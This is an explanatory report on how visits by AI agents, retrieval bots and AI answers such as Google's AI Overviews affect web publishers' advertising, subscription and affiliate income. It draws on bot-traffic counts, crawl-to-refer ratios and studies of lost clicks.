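# When AI agents visit websites instead of people: what happens to advertising, subscriptions and the incentive to publish

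## How does a website earn money from a human visit?

An AI agent is software built on a language model that carries out a task for a person, such as reading pages, comparing products or filling in forms. Agents visit many websites, most of which are free to read because human readers bring in money in other ways. The publisher sells advertising space beside the text, earns commission on things readers buy afterwards, or persuades a few readers to subscribe. ("Publisher" here means anyone who makes content available on the web, as in the *Publisher CR final decision* from Britain's competition authority, the CMA.) An agent that reads the same page and reports back to its user usually brings in none of this money.

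A website can benefit from a human visit in four ways. The reader may see or click an advertisement. The reader may follow a link to a shop and buy something, and the shop then pays the site an affiliate commission. The visit may bring the reader closer to subscribing or buying one of the site's own products. It also produces data about which article the reader chose, what link led there and how far down the page the reader scrolled. The Media Copilot's *What publishers should get from AI besides money* (2026) describes this data as often overlooked. The data rarely earns much alone, but it helps a site decide what to publish and whom to ask for money, and bidders for advertising space also use it.

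### The sale of one advertisement

The automated auction was the important invention for hobbyist bloggers, who can't employ people to sell their advertising space as a large newspaper can. Washington Monthly (2026) credits DoubleClick, which pioneered these auctions in the mid-1990s, with letting local papers, small magazines and individual bloggers sell banner space to national and global brands that would otherwise never have dealt with them.

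Prebid, an open-source project whose code runs such auctions, describes the simplest and most common kind. A reader's browser requests a page, and the publisher's server returns it with instructions to load the auction code. The code runs in the browser, where it gathers details about the page and the reader, including any consent choices and the publisher's minimum price, and sends them to bidders the publisher has selected. Each bidder has a fixed time to reply with a price and the address of an advertisement. The code passes the bids to an ad server, a program that compares them with the publisher's other offers, such as campaigns that advertisers have booked directly. The browser then displays the winning advertisement in the empty slot.

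A lower bid can win an ad auction if it is more likely to produce a billable impression. *Auction model*, a help page for Google's ad server, gives the example of a $10 bid with a 10% chance of producing one and a $5 bid with a 50% chance. The expected values are $1 and $2.50, so Google picks the $5 bid. When the billable impression occurs, the advertiser pays $5 and the publisher receives that amount minus Google's share.

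An impression is one recorded display of one ad, and advertisers usually pay a price per thousand impressions, called the CPM. The IAB Tech Lab and Media Rating Council's *Desktop Display Impression Measurement Guidelines* (2017) set out the industry's conditions for counting an impression. The user's browser must request the ad, and the ad must load and at least begin to render. A site may not count an impression just because its server sent out the page, since that is the step furthest from the user seeing the ad. If a browser fetches a page in advance in case the user clicks on it, an impression doesn't count until the user asks for the page and the ad starts to appear. Whoever counts impressions must also filter out invalid traffic, the industry's term for impressions and clicks with no genuine human audience.

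An advertisement can meet these conditions without anybody looking at it. No part of it has to appear on the screen, which the industry measures separately as a viewable impression. An impression is therefore a fairly loose proxy for a person's attention. Some advertisers pay per click instead, which ties the charge to something the reader does.

### From a first visit to a subscription

Subscriptions come from a small minority of readers, mostly after repeated visits. Belyus (2025), in *Piano Media Benchmarks*, reported on publishers that use subscription software from her company, Piano. At the median site, 65.8% of a month's visitors opened exactly one page, 9.7% opened five or more, and 3.9% opened ten or more.

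Many news sites use an article limit to separate regular readers from occasional ones. *Keeping out the Masses* (2019) distinguishes hard paywalls, which admit only subscribers, from soft or metered ones, which allow some free reading first. The meter is often a short script that runs in the reader's browser and counts articles. Hard paywalls can greatly reduce a site's audience. The Times reportedly lost 90% of its traffic after introducing one.

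*Engagement vs. Commitment* (Yan and Miller, 2026) studies a European newspaper whose meter gave unregistered readers five free articles a month and registered readers ten, then asked them to pay about $35 a month. *What do news readers want?* (Martin, Pfiffer and Vasserman, 2026) studies a newspaper in a large US city. Its meter allowed two to four free articles in any 30 or 60 days, and readers were never told how many they had left. Subscribers paid a low introductory price that later rose sharply. About half stayed for at least a month after the increase, and more than a quarter stayed for at least six months.

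Registration is the middle stage of the funnel. The reader pays nothing but provides an email address, which lets the site recognise and write to them. FT Strategies' *The Power of Registration* notes that news publishers have long used registration to collect first-party data, which a site gathers from its own audience. In Piano's data, registered readers were 30 times as likely to subscribe as anonymous ones, though part of that gap must reflect the kind of people who register. A trial often follows, usually at a reduced price. Belyus found that only 8% of Piano's clients offered a free one.

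A paywall drives most readers away but can still increase subscriptions. At a major US newspaper with 209.2 million page views over a year, 59.2% of readers who met the paywall left at once and about two in 1,000 subscribed immediately, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Subscription required newspaper paywalls scatter most readers but provide surprising value*. The newspaper had switched between allowing three and four free articles, so the researchers could compare nearly identical readers who did and didn't meet the paywall. Those who did were 84 times as likely to subscribe. Yan and Miller found that purchases rose by about 10% at the eleventh article, from a base of 0.33%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because reaching the eleventh article raised a reader's chance of seeing a subscription prompt by only about half a percentage point.

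Readers differ greatly in how they respond to a paywall. Martin and colleagues sorted visits by how much the person had read in recent weeks and found that the heaviest readers were more than 100 times as likely as the lightest to subscribe when they met a paywall. Light readers made up a larger share of the audience for the most popular articles. In the University of Notre Dame study, people who came directly to the site were also much more likely to stay after meeting the paywall than people who came from search engines or social media.

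A subscriber is worth far more than a page of advertising. Belyus put the median value over three years at $107.66 for a monthly subscriber and $188.49 for an annual one. The gap is largely because more monthly subscribers cancel. After 13 months, 24% of them remained, compared with 68% of annual subscribers. Yan and Miller used a higher figure of $420, which assumes twelve months at the full price of $35 a month. They compared it with the one to three cents of extra advertising income from a reader who spends more time on the site in a given week.

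### Readers, advertisers and search engines

Economists treat this arrangement as a two-sided market, one in which two groups deal with each other through an intermediary. Here the groups are readers and advertisers, and the website stands between them. Anderson and Gabszewicz (2005), in *The media and advertising*, describe media companies as selling a joint product: content to the audience, and access to that audience to advertisers. Anderson and Jullien (2016), in *The advertising-financed business model in two-sided media markets*, write the profit of such a business, leaving aside the cost of the content, as

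profit = (s + R(a)) × N

where s is the subscription price, a the amount of advertising, R(a) the advertising revenue per reader, and N the number of readers. N falls as the "full price" of reading rises. That price is s + γa, the money the reader pays plus the annoyance of the advertisements, with γ standing for the annoyance of one advertisement in dollars.

Each advertisement on a site brings in revenue but also annoys readers, which lowers the subscription price they will pay. A site that charges its readers therefore earns the most by adding advertisements until the revenue per reader from the last one equals the drop in price it causes. Where advertisers value the audience highly and the advertisements annoy people only a little, the best subscription price is zero, though readers still give up their time. Evans, in *The Economics of Attention Markets*, estimated that American adults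 spent 437 billion hours on advertising-supported media in 2016, time worth at least $7.1 trillion in forgone wages.

The formula multiplies both advertising and subscription income by N, so a site that loses readers earns less from both. N includes only people who might buy something, so a program that copies the text does not increase it.

Publishers came to rely on search engines for much of their traffic. A search engine copied a site's pages into an index, showed people a title and a short extract, and sent some of them to the site through a link. Neither side paid the other. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) sums up the unwritten terms as "crawl freely, return traffic". Publishers who objected to these terms could say so in robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers that dates from 1994, but nothing forced a crawler to obey. By mid-2025, Google's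 search crawler was fetching about 14 pages for every human visitor Google sent back.

*The tiger awakes*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, calls traditional search a quid pro quo and answers written by AI "more of a one-way street". Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many sites, made the same complaint in July 2025, when it began blocking AI crawlers by default unless they paid. Cloudflare had a commercial interest in saying so, because it was introducing a system for charging crawlers, but the CMA also speaks of "a fair exchange of value" between Google and publishers.

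### What one visit is worth

The income of a site that uses all these methods is a sum of three products:

monthly income = (visits × pages per visit × impressions per page × CPM ÷ 1,000) + (new subscribers × value of a subscriber) + (affiliate sales × commission per sale)

A hypothetical site gets 1,000,000 visits a month, with 2 pages a visit and 3 ad impressions a page. That makes 6,000,000 impressions, which it sells at a CPM of $4. It also gains 200 subscribers worth $100 each and makes 1,000 affiliate sales at $4 each.

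| Source of income | Calculation | Monthly income | Per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 6,000 thousand impressions × $4 | $24,000 | 2.4 cents |
| Subscriptions | 200 × $100 | $20,000 | 2.0 cents |
| Affiliate sales | 1,000 × $4 | $4,000 | 0.4 cents |
| Total | | $48,000 | 4.8 cents |

The numbers are illustrative but plausible. Three impressions a page is fewer than the roughly five advertising slots at the newspaper Yan and Miller studied, and $100 is close to Piano's median for a monthly subscriber. Piano's median site showed a subscription offer to 16.3% of its users and had a conversion rate of 0.20%. If that rate refers to people who saw an offer, the two figures imply roughly 330 new subscribers per million users, so 200 per million visits is a reasonable estimate. The $20,000 is the value of those subscribers over their whole stay, and much of the cash arrives in later months.

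A visit can earn much more or less than 4.8 cents. Someone who reads one page, sees three advertisements and leaves brings in 1.2 cents, while one new subscriber brings in as much as 8,000 such visits do. The amount a site loses when a person stops coming therefore depends heavily on who that person is.

Visits and page views are requests to a server, which a program can make as easily as a person can. Turning those requests into money depends on people. Advertisers pay for impressions on people, and filters for invalid traffic are meant to remove the rest from the bill. A subscription requires someone who wants to come back and is willing to pay. An affiliate sale requires a buyer and attribution, the assignment of credit for a purchase to the link that led to it. An agent could fill in the order form for either, but the money would still come from its user. Data about what a program opened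 also reveals much less about a reader's tastes than data about what the reader chose.

### The kinds of AI visitor

Several kinds of software now make these requests, and Bandara and colleagues argue that sites often block all of them because they can't reliably tell them apart. A training crawler copies pages in bulk to train AI models, with no particular user waiting for the result. A retrieval bot fetches a page when someone asks a question, so an AI system can use it to answer.

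An AI answer, such as a Google AI Overview, is a generated reply that appears above links to the source pages or in place of them. It doesn't visit a website, but it may make the user's own visit unnecessary. An agentic browser, such as ChatGPT Atlas or Perplexity Comet, is a web browser in which an agent can navigate, click and type for the user. It loads a page much as an ordinary browser does, so the advertising auction can run even if the user never looks at the page.

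In this report, an "agent visit" is any page request that an AI agent or AI answer service makes on a person's behalf, whether or not it identifies itself. This includes requests from retrieval bots and from agents in agentic browsers, but not from training crawlers.

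## Are agents replacing human visits or adding to them?

AI answers replace some human visits. In the best experiment so far, people clicked through to websites about 40% less often when Google displayed an AI Overview with their search results. Researchers know much less about the effect of agents that open pages and carry out whole tasks for a user. Counts of bot traffic get more attention, but a bot's request to a server doesn't show that a person stayed away.

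### Counts of bot traffic

In June 2026 Cloudflare announced that bots were making more requests for web pages than people were, with 57.5% of the total, according to *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had predicted in March that bots wouldn't overtake people until the end of 2027.

Cloudflare also publishes a much lower figure. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's public traffic data, reports that bots made 35.49% of all requests between July and September 2026, up from 30.13% a year earlier. The two figures probably differ because this one includes requests for images and scripts. A person's browser requests a page and then dozens of accompanying files, while a bot collecting only text can stop after the first request. People therefore account for a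 larger share of all requests than of page requests.

Companies that sell protection against bots tend to report higher shares of bot traffic. Thales, a French security company, found that bots made up 53% of the traffic it observed in 2025 (Ticong, 2026, *Bots Now Outnumber Humans Online as Chrome Becomes Their Top Disguise*). TechnologyChecker attributes the higher shares to the pages these companies guard, such as logins and checkouts, which attract more automated abuse than ordinary articles do. Accounts of Thales's data disagree about when bot traffic first exceeded human traffic. Osmonbekov gives 2023, but Hive Security (2026) implies 2024, since it lists a 51% bot share for that year and describes 2025 as the second year in a row with bots ahead.

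These totals cover every kind of bot, including search engine crawlers and attackers' bots looking for weak passwords. In Cloudflare's data for June 2026, AI-related bots made about a third of bot requests, which would be roughly 12% of all requests. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) reports a similar figure of 13%, found by the data company 51Degrees.

TollBit, which sells publishers tools for charging AI companies, counted one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits to its customers' sites in the last quarter of 2025, according to Digiday. That is about 3% of the two combined. The share had risen from one in 200 at the start of that year to one in 50 by the second quarter, according to TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025).

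Agent visits are only part of this AI traffic. Cloudflare sorts requests from AI bots by purpose, and between July and September 2026 it attributed 47.62% to training, 8.26% to search indexing and 3.66% to fetching pages in response to a user's request. Most of the rest came from bots with mixed purposes. The 3.66% is probably too low. In September, one bot that fetches pages for users of Anthropic's Claude made 5.72% of all requests from verified bots, AI or otherwise, so Cloudflare presumably classifies much of its traffic under another purpose. The mix also depends on the site. On national news sites in the second quarter of 2025, TollBit counted almost five requests from retrieval bots for every one from a training crawler.

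HUMAN Security, another company that sells protection against bots, reported the largest increase, with traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms growing by 7,851%, or about 80-fold, in a year. But agents started from almost nothing, and *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) notes that they remained a tiny percentage of the total. Training crawlers still accounted for 67.5% of the AI-driven traffic in HUMAN Security's data. Growth has since been uneven, and HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) reports that agent traffic rose 14.8% in June 2026 and fell in July. Publishers received a larger share of agent traffic in July than any other sector.

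Some companies use the word "agent" much more loosely. DataDome, a competitor of HUMAN Security, recorded 17.7 billion "AI agent" requests in the second quarter of 2026, up 45%, according to Digiday (2026). But DataDome (2026) attributes 9.05 billion of them to two Meta bots. One collects training data and the other builds a search index, so neither was carrying out a task for anyone. The two bots also produced about four fifths of the increase, if the 45% is measured against the previous quarter.

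All these counts depend on recognising bots correctly, and errors can make them too high or too low. A bot usually identifies itself with a line of text called a user agent, which any program can fake. *81.8% Of My 'AI Assistant' Traffic Was Fake* (Forrester, 2026) checked the visitors to one new website and found that most of the apparent AI assistants were impostors. One new site can't represent the web, but this result shows how easily counts that rely on user agents can be wrong.

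Site logs can also record real agents as human visitors. TollBit found that Perplexity's Comet browser appears to run tasks from the user's own computer, so its requests come from a home internet address and carry the same user agent as Chrome. A log can therefore miss such agents while overcounting the AI assistants that identify themselves.

Changes at Cloudflare can also affect the numbers. The share of traffic it counts as bots jumped by about two percentage points on 24 September 2026, on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed what it classifies as automated, since people and bots in three distant countries are unlikely to change their behaviour overnight.

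### Why requests don't equal lost readers

An agent can make many more requests than a person would for the same task. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, Sandi Besen of IBM Research gives the example of a research agent that runs about 20 searches for one question. If it opened five results from each search, it would make about 100 page requests. A person might open two pages for the same question.

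Agents can account for most traffic even when few people use them. Suppose 100 people each look something up and open two pages, making 200 requests in total. If ten of them switch to an agent that opens 100 pages per question, people make 180 requests and agents make 1,000. Agents then account for 85% of the traffic, although human visits have fallen by only 10%.

Site logs can also undercount AI use, because an AI service that stores a copy of a page can answer several users from one request. In TollBit's tests, Gemini reused a page for 15 minutes and ChatGPT for 30 minutes, while Claude was still using its copy after 16 days. A popular page could lose many readers to an AI system while its log shows a single visit.

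TollBit suggests that AI requests are replacing human ones because AI requests are rising while human requests fall. On lifestyle sites, human requests fell by 45% between the first and second quarters of 2025, and AI requests rose by 43%. These percentages apply to very different quantities. A site with 5,000 human requests and 100 AI requests, which is TollBit's overall ratio for the second quarter, would lose 2,250 human requests and gain 43 AI requests. Either each new AI request replaced about 50 human ones, or most of the decline had another cause.

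### Pages fetched and visitors sent back

The crawl-to-refer ratio is the number of pages a company's bots fetch for each human visitor the company sends back. A high ratio means that sites get few visitors in return for the pages an AI company's bots fetch. TechnologyChecker took the following ratios from Cloudflare's data for 2026.

| Company | 28 days to 22 June | 28 days to 1 August | July to September |
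|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4,580 | 1,782 | 988 |
| Perplexity | 186 | 303 | 1,083 |
| OpenAI | 848 | 233 | 309 |
| Google | 5 | 4.79 | 4.88 |

The crawl-to-referral ratios for AI companies change sharply from month to month. In September, Perplexity's was 2,283 and Anthropic's was 555, whereas Anthropic's had been the higher of the two in June. The French company Mistral had a ratio of 310,122 for the quarter and an infinite one for September, when it had no recorded referrals. AI companies send so few visitors that a small change in referrals moves the ratio a lot, and a burst of crawling for a new model can too. Some referrals also go uncounted, because visitors who tap a link in a mobile app often arrive without any record of where they came from.

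Even a stable ratio wouldn't measure lost readers. It includes training crawls, which aren't made in response to a user's request, and it doesn't show how many people would have visited a site if the AI system didn't exist. Anthropic's ratio fell by more than 75% between June and the third quarter, but the number of people its products kept away from websites didn't necessarily fall by the same proportion.

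Ratios also vary with the sites in the sample. On the sites that TollBit tracks, Google sent 454 visitors for every 100 pages its crawler fetched in the second quarter of 2024, and 312 a year later. Across Cloudflare's much broader set of sites, Google's crawler fetches nearly five pages for each visitor Google sends. The decline within TollBit's data is more informative than the gap between the two sources, because both TollBit figures come from the same method.

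Google sends most sites far more visitors than the AI companies do. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a report by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear on Cloudflare's own data, puts Google's share of referrals at about 88%. TollBit put the share from AI apps at about 0.1% in the second quarter of 2025, when Google sent 831 visitors for each one from an AI app. A site can therefore lose more visits from a change in how people use Google's results page than it gains from chatbot links.

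### An experiment with Google's AI Overviews

The strongest evidence on lost visits comes from a randomised experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). The researchers built a Chrome extension that recorded people's searches and clicks and could alter Google's results page as it loaded. In January 2026 they recruited Americans through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Of the 3,710 people who started the screening survey, 1,065 entered the experiment.

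The extension assigned each person at random to one of three groups for two weeks:

- The 396 people in the control group saw Google's results as usual.
- For 374 people, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space.
- For 295 people, it sent every search to AI Mode, Google's conversational search page.

More than 95% of people in the first two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure whether anything had changed, so they are unlikely to have worked out what the researchers were testing and clicked differently as a result.

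Agarwal and Sen compared the first two groups on searches where Google tried to show an AI Overview. They published a draft in April and a revision in June, summarised in *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026). Organic clicks are clicks on ordinary results rather than advertisements, and a zero-click search ends without the user opening any result.

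| | April draft | June revision |
|---|---|---|
| Searches in the first two groups | 70,132 | 68,089 |
| Share that triggered an AI Overview | 42% | 41% |
| Organic clicks per search, Overview shown | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Organic clicks per search, Overview hidden | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Zero-click searches, Overview shown | 72% | 73% |
| Zero-click searches, Overview hidden | 54% | 54% |
| Effect of the Overview on organic clicks | −38% | −39.8% |
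| Effect of the Overview on zero-click searches | +33% | +34.5% |

On searches that didn't trigger an AI Overview, the extension had nothing to remove, and the two groups clicked at about the same rate. This is good evidence that AI Overviews caused the difference. AI Overviews also didn't lead people to search more often, so extra searches didn't make up for any of the lost clicks.

The 39.8% applies only to searches with an AI Overview, which were fewer than half. Across all searches in the April draft, people made 0.52 organic clicks per search with AI Overviews and 0.64 without them, a loss of about 19%. The 19% is the better estimate of how much Google traffic a typical site loses, and it will grow if Google shows AI Overviews on more searches.

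The loss came almost entirely from AI Overviews at the top of the page. When the extension removed one of these, organic clicks rose by 88%, with the largest gain for the first organic result. Removing an AI Overview lower on the page made no measurable difference. However, Google chooses the position, so searches with an AI Overview at the top may differ from the rest in other ways.

The effect also seems to depend on the type of search. It was clear for informational searches, which made up 71% of the total. PPC Land reports no clear effect on searches for a particular website or for something to buy, but there were too few of these to rule one out. A site that answers factual questions is probably more at risk than a shop.

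Clicks on advertisements, which matter mostly for Google's own income, didn't change measurably. These clicks were rare, at about 0.02 per search, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The original plan, registered in January (Agarwal and Sen, 2026, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*), called for about 1,500 people, which would have given a more precise answer.

In a survey after the two weeks, people with AI Overviews and people without them gave Google nearly identical ratings for overall satisfaction, the quality of information and the ease of finding it. In *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, an interview by Seufert, Agarwal accepted that people might forget a slight convenience by the time they answered. A large benefit to users is therefore unlikely, but the survey doesn't rule out a small one, such as a few seconds saved on each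 search.

The AI Mode group clicked even less, averaging 0.36 organic clicks per search compared with 0.53 in the control group. The researchers counted a whole conversation as one search, which if anything makes the AI Mode figure too high. But many people in this group uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, and those who remained rated their searches more than a point lower on a five-point scale for both satisfaction and quality. Because those who left probably differed from those who stayed, Agarwal and Sen call these results exploratory.

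The experiment covered only paid volunteers in one country, all on desktop computers, while phones produce more than half of human web traffic in Cloudflare's data. It initially lasted only two weeks. About 60% of participants then kept the extension, and the researchers swapped the two main groups, so that people who had seen AI Overviews stopped seeing them and the others started. The results were consistent with the first period, which makes a quirk of the original groups a less likely explanation. People could still change their habits over several years.

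### Evidence from Wikipedia and browsing records

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates how Google's AI Overviews affected visits to Wikipedia. Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024 but didn't bring them to the European Union until early 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe. The paper compares visits from search engines to the same articles in different languages, before and after May 2024.

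This method is called difference-in-differences. The average English article in the German comparison had 4,222.13 search visits a month from December 2023 to April 2024, and 3,559.10 from May to December 2024. The German version of the same article went from 624.45 to 556.75. The calculation is

English: 3,559.10 ÷ 4,222.13 = 0.8430

German: 556.75 ÷ 624.45 = 0.8916

English relative to German: 0.8430 ÷ 0.8916 = 0.9455

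English articles therefore lost 5.45% of their search visits relative to German ones and 4.82% relative to French ones. From the two comparisons, the researchers estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million search visits a month.

This is much smaller than the 39.8% in the experiment, partly because it averages over all search visits to English Wikipedia, including those from countries without AI Overviews and from searches that didn't trigger one. If the whole loss fell on American readers, it would be about 13% of their search visits, which is closer to the experiment's 19% for all searches. The true American figure is probably lower, because Google extended AI Overviews to other countries from August 2024. Wikipedia may also differ from other sites, since it ranks near the top of many searches and AI Overviews cite it often.

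The result assumes that English and German traffic would have moved in parallel without AI Overviews. A test with an artificial start date before May 2024 found no significant effect, which supports this assumption. But the result is no longer statistically significant if the two editions drifted apart after May by more than 40% of their largest earlier drift. The estimate also changes a lot with the comparison language. Using Japanese articles, over a shorter period, gives a loss of 16.53%. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

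The Pew Research Center studied a more representative group of people but couldn't control what they saw. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the AI Overview in 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

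Longer searches and questions trigger AI Overviews more often, and people may click less after such searches anyway. The gap in clicks remained when Chapekis and colleagues controlled for the length and form of the search and for differences between people, but they make no claim about cause. They also had to rerun the searches in April to see which ones produced an AI Overview, so they will have misclassified some. Google objected to what it called "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land.

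Pew's 1% figure is roughly compatible with Agarwal and Sen's finding that links inside AI Overviews received about 8% of all clicks. Pew's figure is a share of visits to a results page, and most of those visits led to no click. In Pew's data, people clicked on a cited source about once for every eight clicks on an ordinary result. Being cited brings a site some visitors, but far fewer than the AI Overview takes from the results below it.

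Marketing companies have reported larger losses. PPC Land lists two analyses by Ahrefs, which found that the top result lost 34.5% of its clicks in the first and 58% in the second. It also lists an analysis by Seer Interactive, which found that organic clicks fell by 61% and clicks on advertisements by 68%. These studies compare different searches or different periods, so their results also include the effects of anything else that differed. The randomised experiment found no fall in advertising clicks, so the fall Seer reported may have had other causes.

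### Google's reply about the quality of clicks

Google doesn't accept that AI Overviews harm websites in the way these studies suggest. Liz Reid, who runs its search product, has said that clicks after an AI Overview are "higher-quality clicks" from people who are more intent on buying and spend more time on the site. On this view, AI Overviews mostly remove visits from people who would have glanced at a page and left.

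If AI Overviews mostly removed worthless clicks, as claimed, the remaining clicks should be better on average. Suppose 20% of clicks after an AI Overview end in a quick exit, and every click the AI Overview prevents would have ended that way too. With 0.37 clicks remaining and 0.25 prevented, hiding the AI Overviews would raise the share of quick exits from 20% to about 52%. An experiment of this size should detect a change that large.

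Agarwal and Sen found, in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, no meaningful difference in how often people used the back button to return to Google, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, or how long they spent on the page. They conclude that the remaining visits don't make up for the missing ones. For publishers to break even, each remaining click would have to be worth about 68% more than before (0.62 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 1.68).

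A narrower version of Google's claim could still be true. The experiment didn't measure purchases or subscriptions, so it doesn't show whether the remaining visitors are more likely to buy. Time on a page is also a noisy measure. Because the clearest losses came from informational searches, the missing readers may have been less likely than average to spend money, but they would still have seen advertisements, and some might have come back.

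### Other reasons for falling traffic

A news site can lose readers for reasons unrelated to AI. Some people who used to open a newspaper's home page every morning no longer do, and an AI Overview can't have intercepted those visits because they never passed through a search page. The habit was weakening long before 2024. Agarwal and Sen note that over the previous decade publishers had moved from direct traffic towards search engines, social media and news aggregators.

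This limits how much of a site's decline AI Overviews can explain. If a newspaper gets 30% of its visits from Google and loses 19% of those, as in the experiment, its total traffic falls by about 6%. If its total traffic has fallen by 30%, most of the loss must have other causes, unless its readers' searches trigger AI Overviews unusually often.

Search visits to Wikipedia also fell in languages where AI Overviews weren't yet standard. Between the two periods, visits to the average article fell by 15.7% in English, 10.8% in German and 11.5% in French. Comparing only English Wikipedia's traffic before and after May 2024 would therefore attribute about three times as much loss to AI Overviews as the comparison across languages supports. Part of the shared decline may be seasonal, as the first period covers winter and early spring and the second covers the summer.

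Publishers' total traffic figures don't show how much each of these causes contributes. Human visits to the sites TollBit tracks fell by 9.4% between the first and second quarters of 2025, rose by 1% in the third and fell by 5% in the fourth. Weiss and colleagues report that human traffic to some heavily crawled categories of site fell by as much as 40% in less than a year, but AI companies may crawl the same kinds of site that readers are leaving for other reasons.

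AI could also be causing some of the decline outside search. A person who asks a chatbot about the news may skip both Google and the newspaper's home page. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research that found people browsed smaller websites less after they started using chatbots, and that Wikipedia articles lost more readers if they resembled ChatGPT's answers. They also cite a study in which Reddit communities gained comments and commenters after AI Overviews arrived. Reddit doesn't usually rank among the top search results, but AI Overviews often link to it, so it had more to gain from a citation and less to lose.

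Fading news habits are a good reason to doubt that AI caused the whole decline at news sites. But they can't explain why one group in the experiment clicked less than the other, because random assignment spread people with those habits evenly across the groups.

### Browsing that people delegate entirely

The experiment, the Wikipedia study and the Pew data all cover AI answers on a search page, where a person typed a search, saw the results and could have clicked. Someone who hands a whole task to an agent may never see a results page, so the effect on human visits could be larger or smaller.

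Whether an agent's visits replace human ones depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Ambhi Ganesan of IBM Consulting gives the example of shopping for shoes, which now means looking through ten pairs and comparing prices. An agent that did this would replace human visits to all those pages. An agent that checked the price of one pair every hour for a month would add hundreds of visits that no person would have made. If an agent draws up a shortlist and its user opens two of the pages, some human visits disappear and the rest come from someone closer to buying.

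Traffic logs can't show whether an agent's visit replaced a human visit or added to it, even if they identify the agent correctly, because they don't record the visits people decided not to make. HUMAN Security's figures show that agents are visiting publishers more often than before, but not how many of those visits replaced a reader's. The closest experimental evidence comes from the AI Mode group in Agarwal and Sen's study, but people in that group still asked questions and chose links themselves.

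Delegation also seems to be at an early stage. The research firm PitchBook estimated in July 2026 that agents were handling only about 1% of the work that people could plausibly give them, according to Osmonbekov. PitchBook analyst Rudy Yang blamed unsolved problems with payments and legal liability. Any loss of human visits so far is therefore more likely to come from AI answers than from agents acting alone. Testing directly whether agents replace human visits would require tracking users rather than websites, for example by giving an agentic browser to a random half of a group of volunteers and counting the pages that each half opened themselves.

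## What happens when an agent opens a page that carries advertising?

The advertising money from an agent's visit depends first on whether the agent runs the page's advertising code. If it does, the money then depends on whether anyone recognises the agent as software, because industry rules exclude known bots from what advertisers are charged for. An agent can get the text of a page in four ways.

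| Route | Does an auction run? | Does an impression count? | Who pays for the ad? | Who pays to serve the page? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored copy | No | No | Nobody | Whoever holds the copy |
| Simple fetch | No | No | Nobody | The site |
| Remote automated browser | Yes, unless a filter stops it | At first, but filters should remove it | The advertiser, if the filters fail | The site |
| Agentic browser on the user's computer | Yes, unless a filter stops it | Yes, unless a filter recognises the agent | The advertiser, if the impression stands | The site |

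### Routes that load no advertisements

An AI system that answers a user's question from a stored copy of a page sends nothing to the website. The copy may come from the AI company's own earlier crawl or from a search engine's cache. In AdExchanger's *Behind the IAB Tech Lab's new initiative to deal with AI scraping*, Anthony Katsur, chief executive of the IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, gives the example of a chocolate chip cookie recipe. A recipe hardly changes, so one copy can serve hundreds of thousands of people. On the hypothetical site described earlier, with three impressions per page at a CPM of $4, 100,000 page views would have brought in $1,200. Crawlers do return to pages they have already copied, Katsur notes, but a few repeat requests don't replace that many readers.

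In a simple fetch, the program asks the site's server for the page, takes the text from the reply and stops there. Retrieval bots such as ChatGPT-User typically make targeted requests like this and identify themselves, according to Digiday's *WTF is headless browsing, and how are AI agents fueling it?*.

On a site that uses Google's ad server, JavaScript code requests the ad when the browser runs it after the page arrives. Google's *IAB compliance* explains that a browser unable to run this code never contacts the ad server, so the server neither serves nor counts an ad. The site pays to send the page even when no ad is served.

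### Routes that load the whole page

A remote automated browser is a full web browser running on a server, often with no screen attached. It runs the page's scripts, including the code for the ad auction, so bidders receive a request and the winner's ad loads. Google's ad server counts an impression once it has selected and returned an ad. Under industry guidelines, an impression counts slightly later, once the ad has begun to render. The server also logs the visitor's IP address and user agent, which Google's filters later use to look for bots. If the filters identify the visitor as a bot, Google removes the charge for the impression and the site earns nothing from it. Otherwise, the advertiser pays for an ad that only a program loaded.

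TollBit's chief executive, Toshit Panigrahi, told Digiday in 2025 that sites were already serving ads to ChatGPT's agent mode. Other AI bots had been loading ads for longer. DoubleVerify, which checks for advertisers whether their ads reached people, reported in *AI crawlers and scrapers are contributing to an increase* that easily recognised bots made more than 2 billion ad requests a month in late 2024. That was 86% more than a year earlier, and DoubleVerify found that the increase coincided with the spread of AI crawlers and scrapers. A program that only fetches text makes no ad requests, so many of these bots must have loaded pages in full. Most were probably collecting data in bulk, with no user waiting for an answer.

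With an agentic browser on the user's own computer, the agent loads the page in the same program the user reads the news with. The ad auction runs as usual. One publishing executive told Digiday that nothing in the browser's request shows whether a person or an AI is in control. The user may also be watching the screen while the agent works, and could then see the ad.

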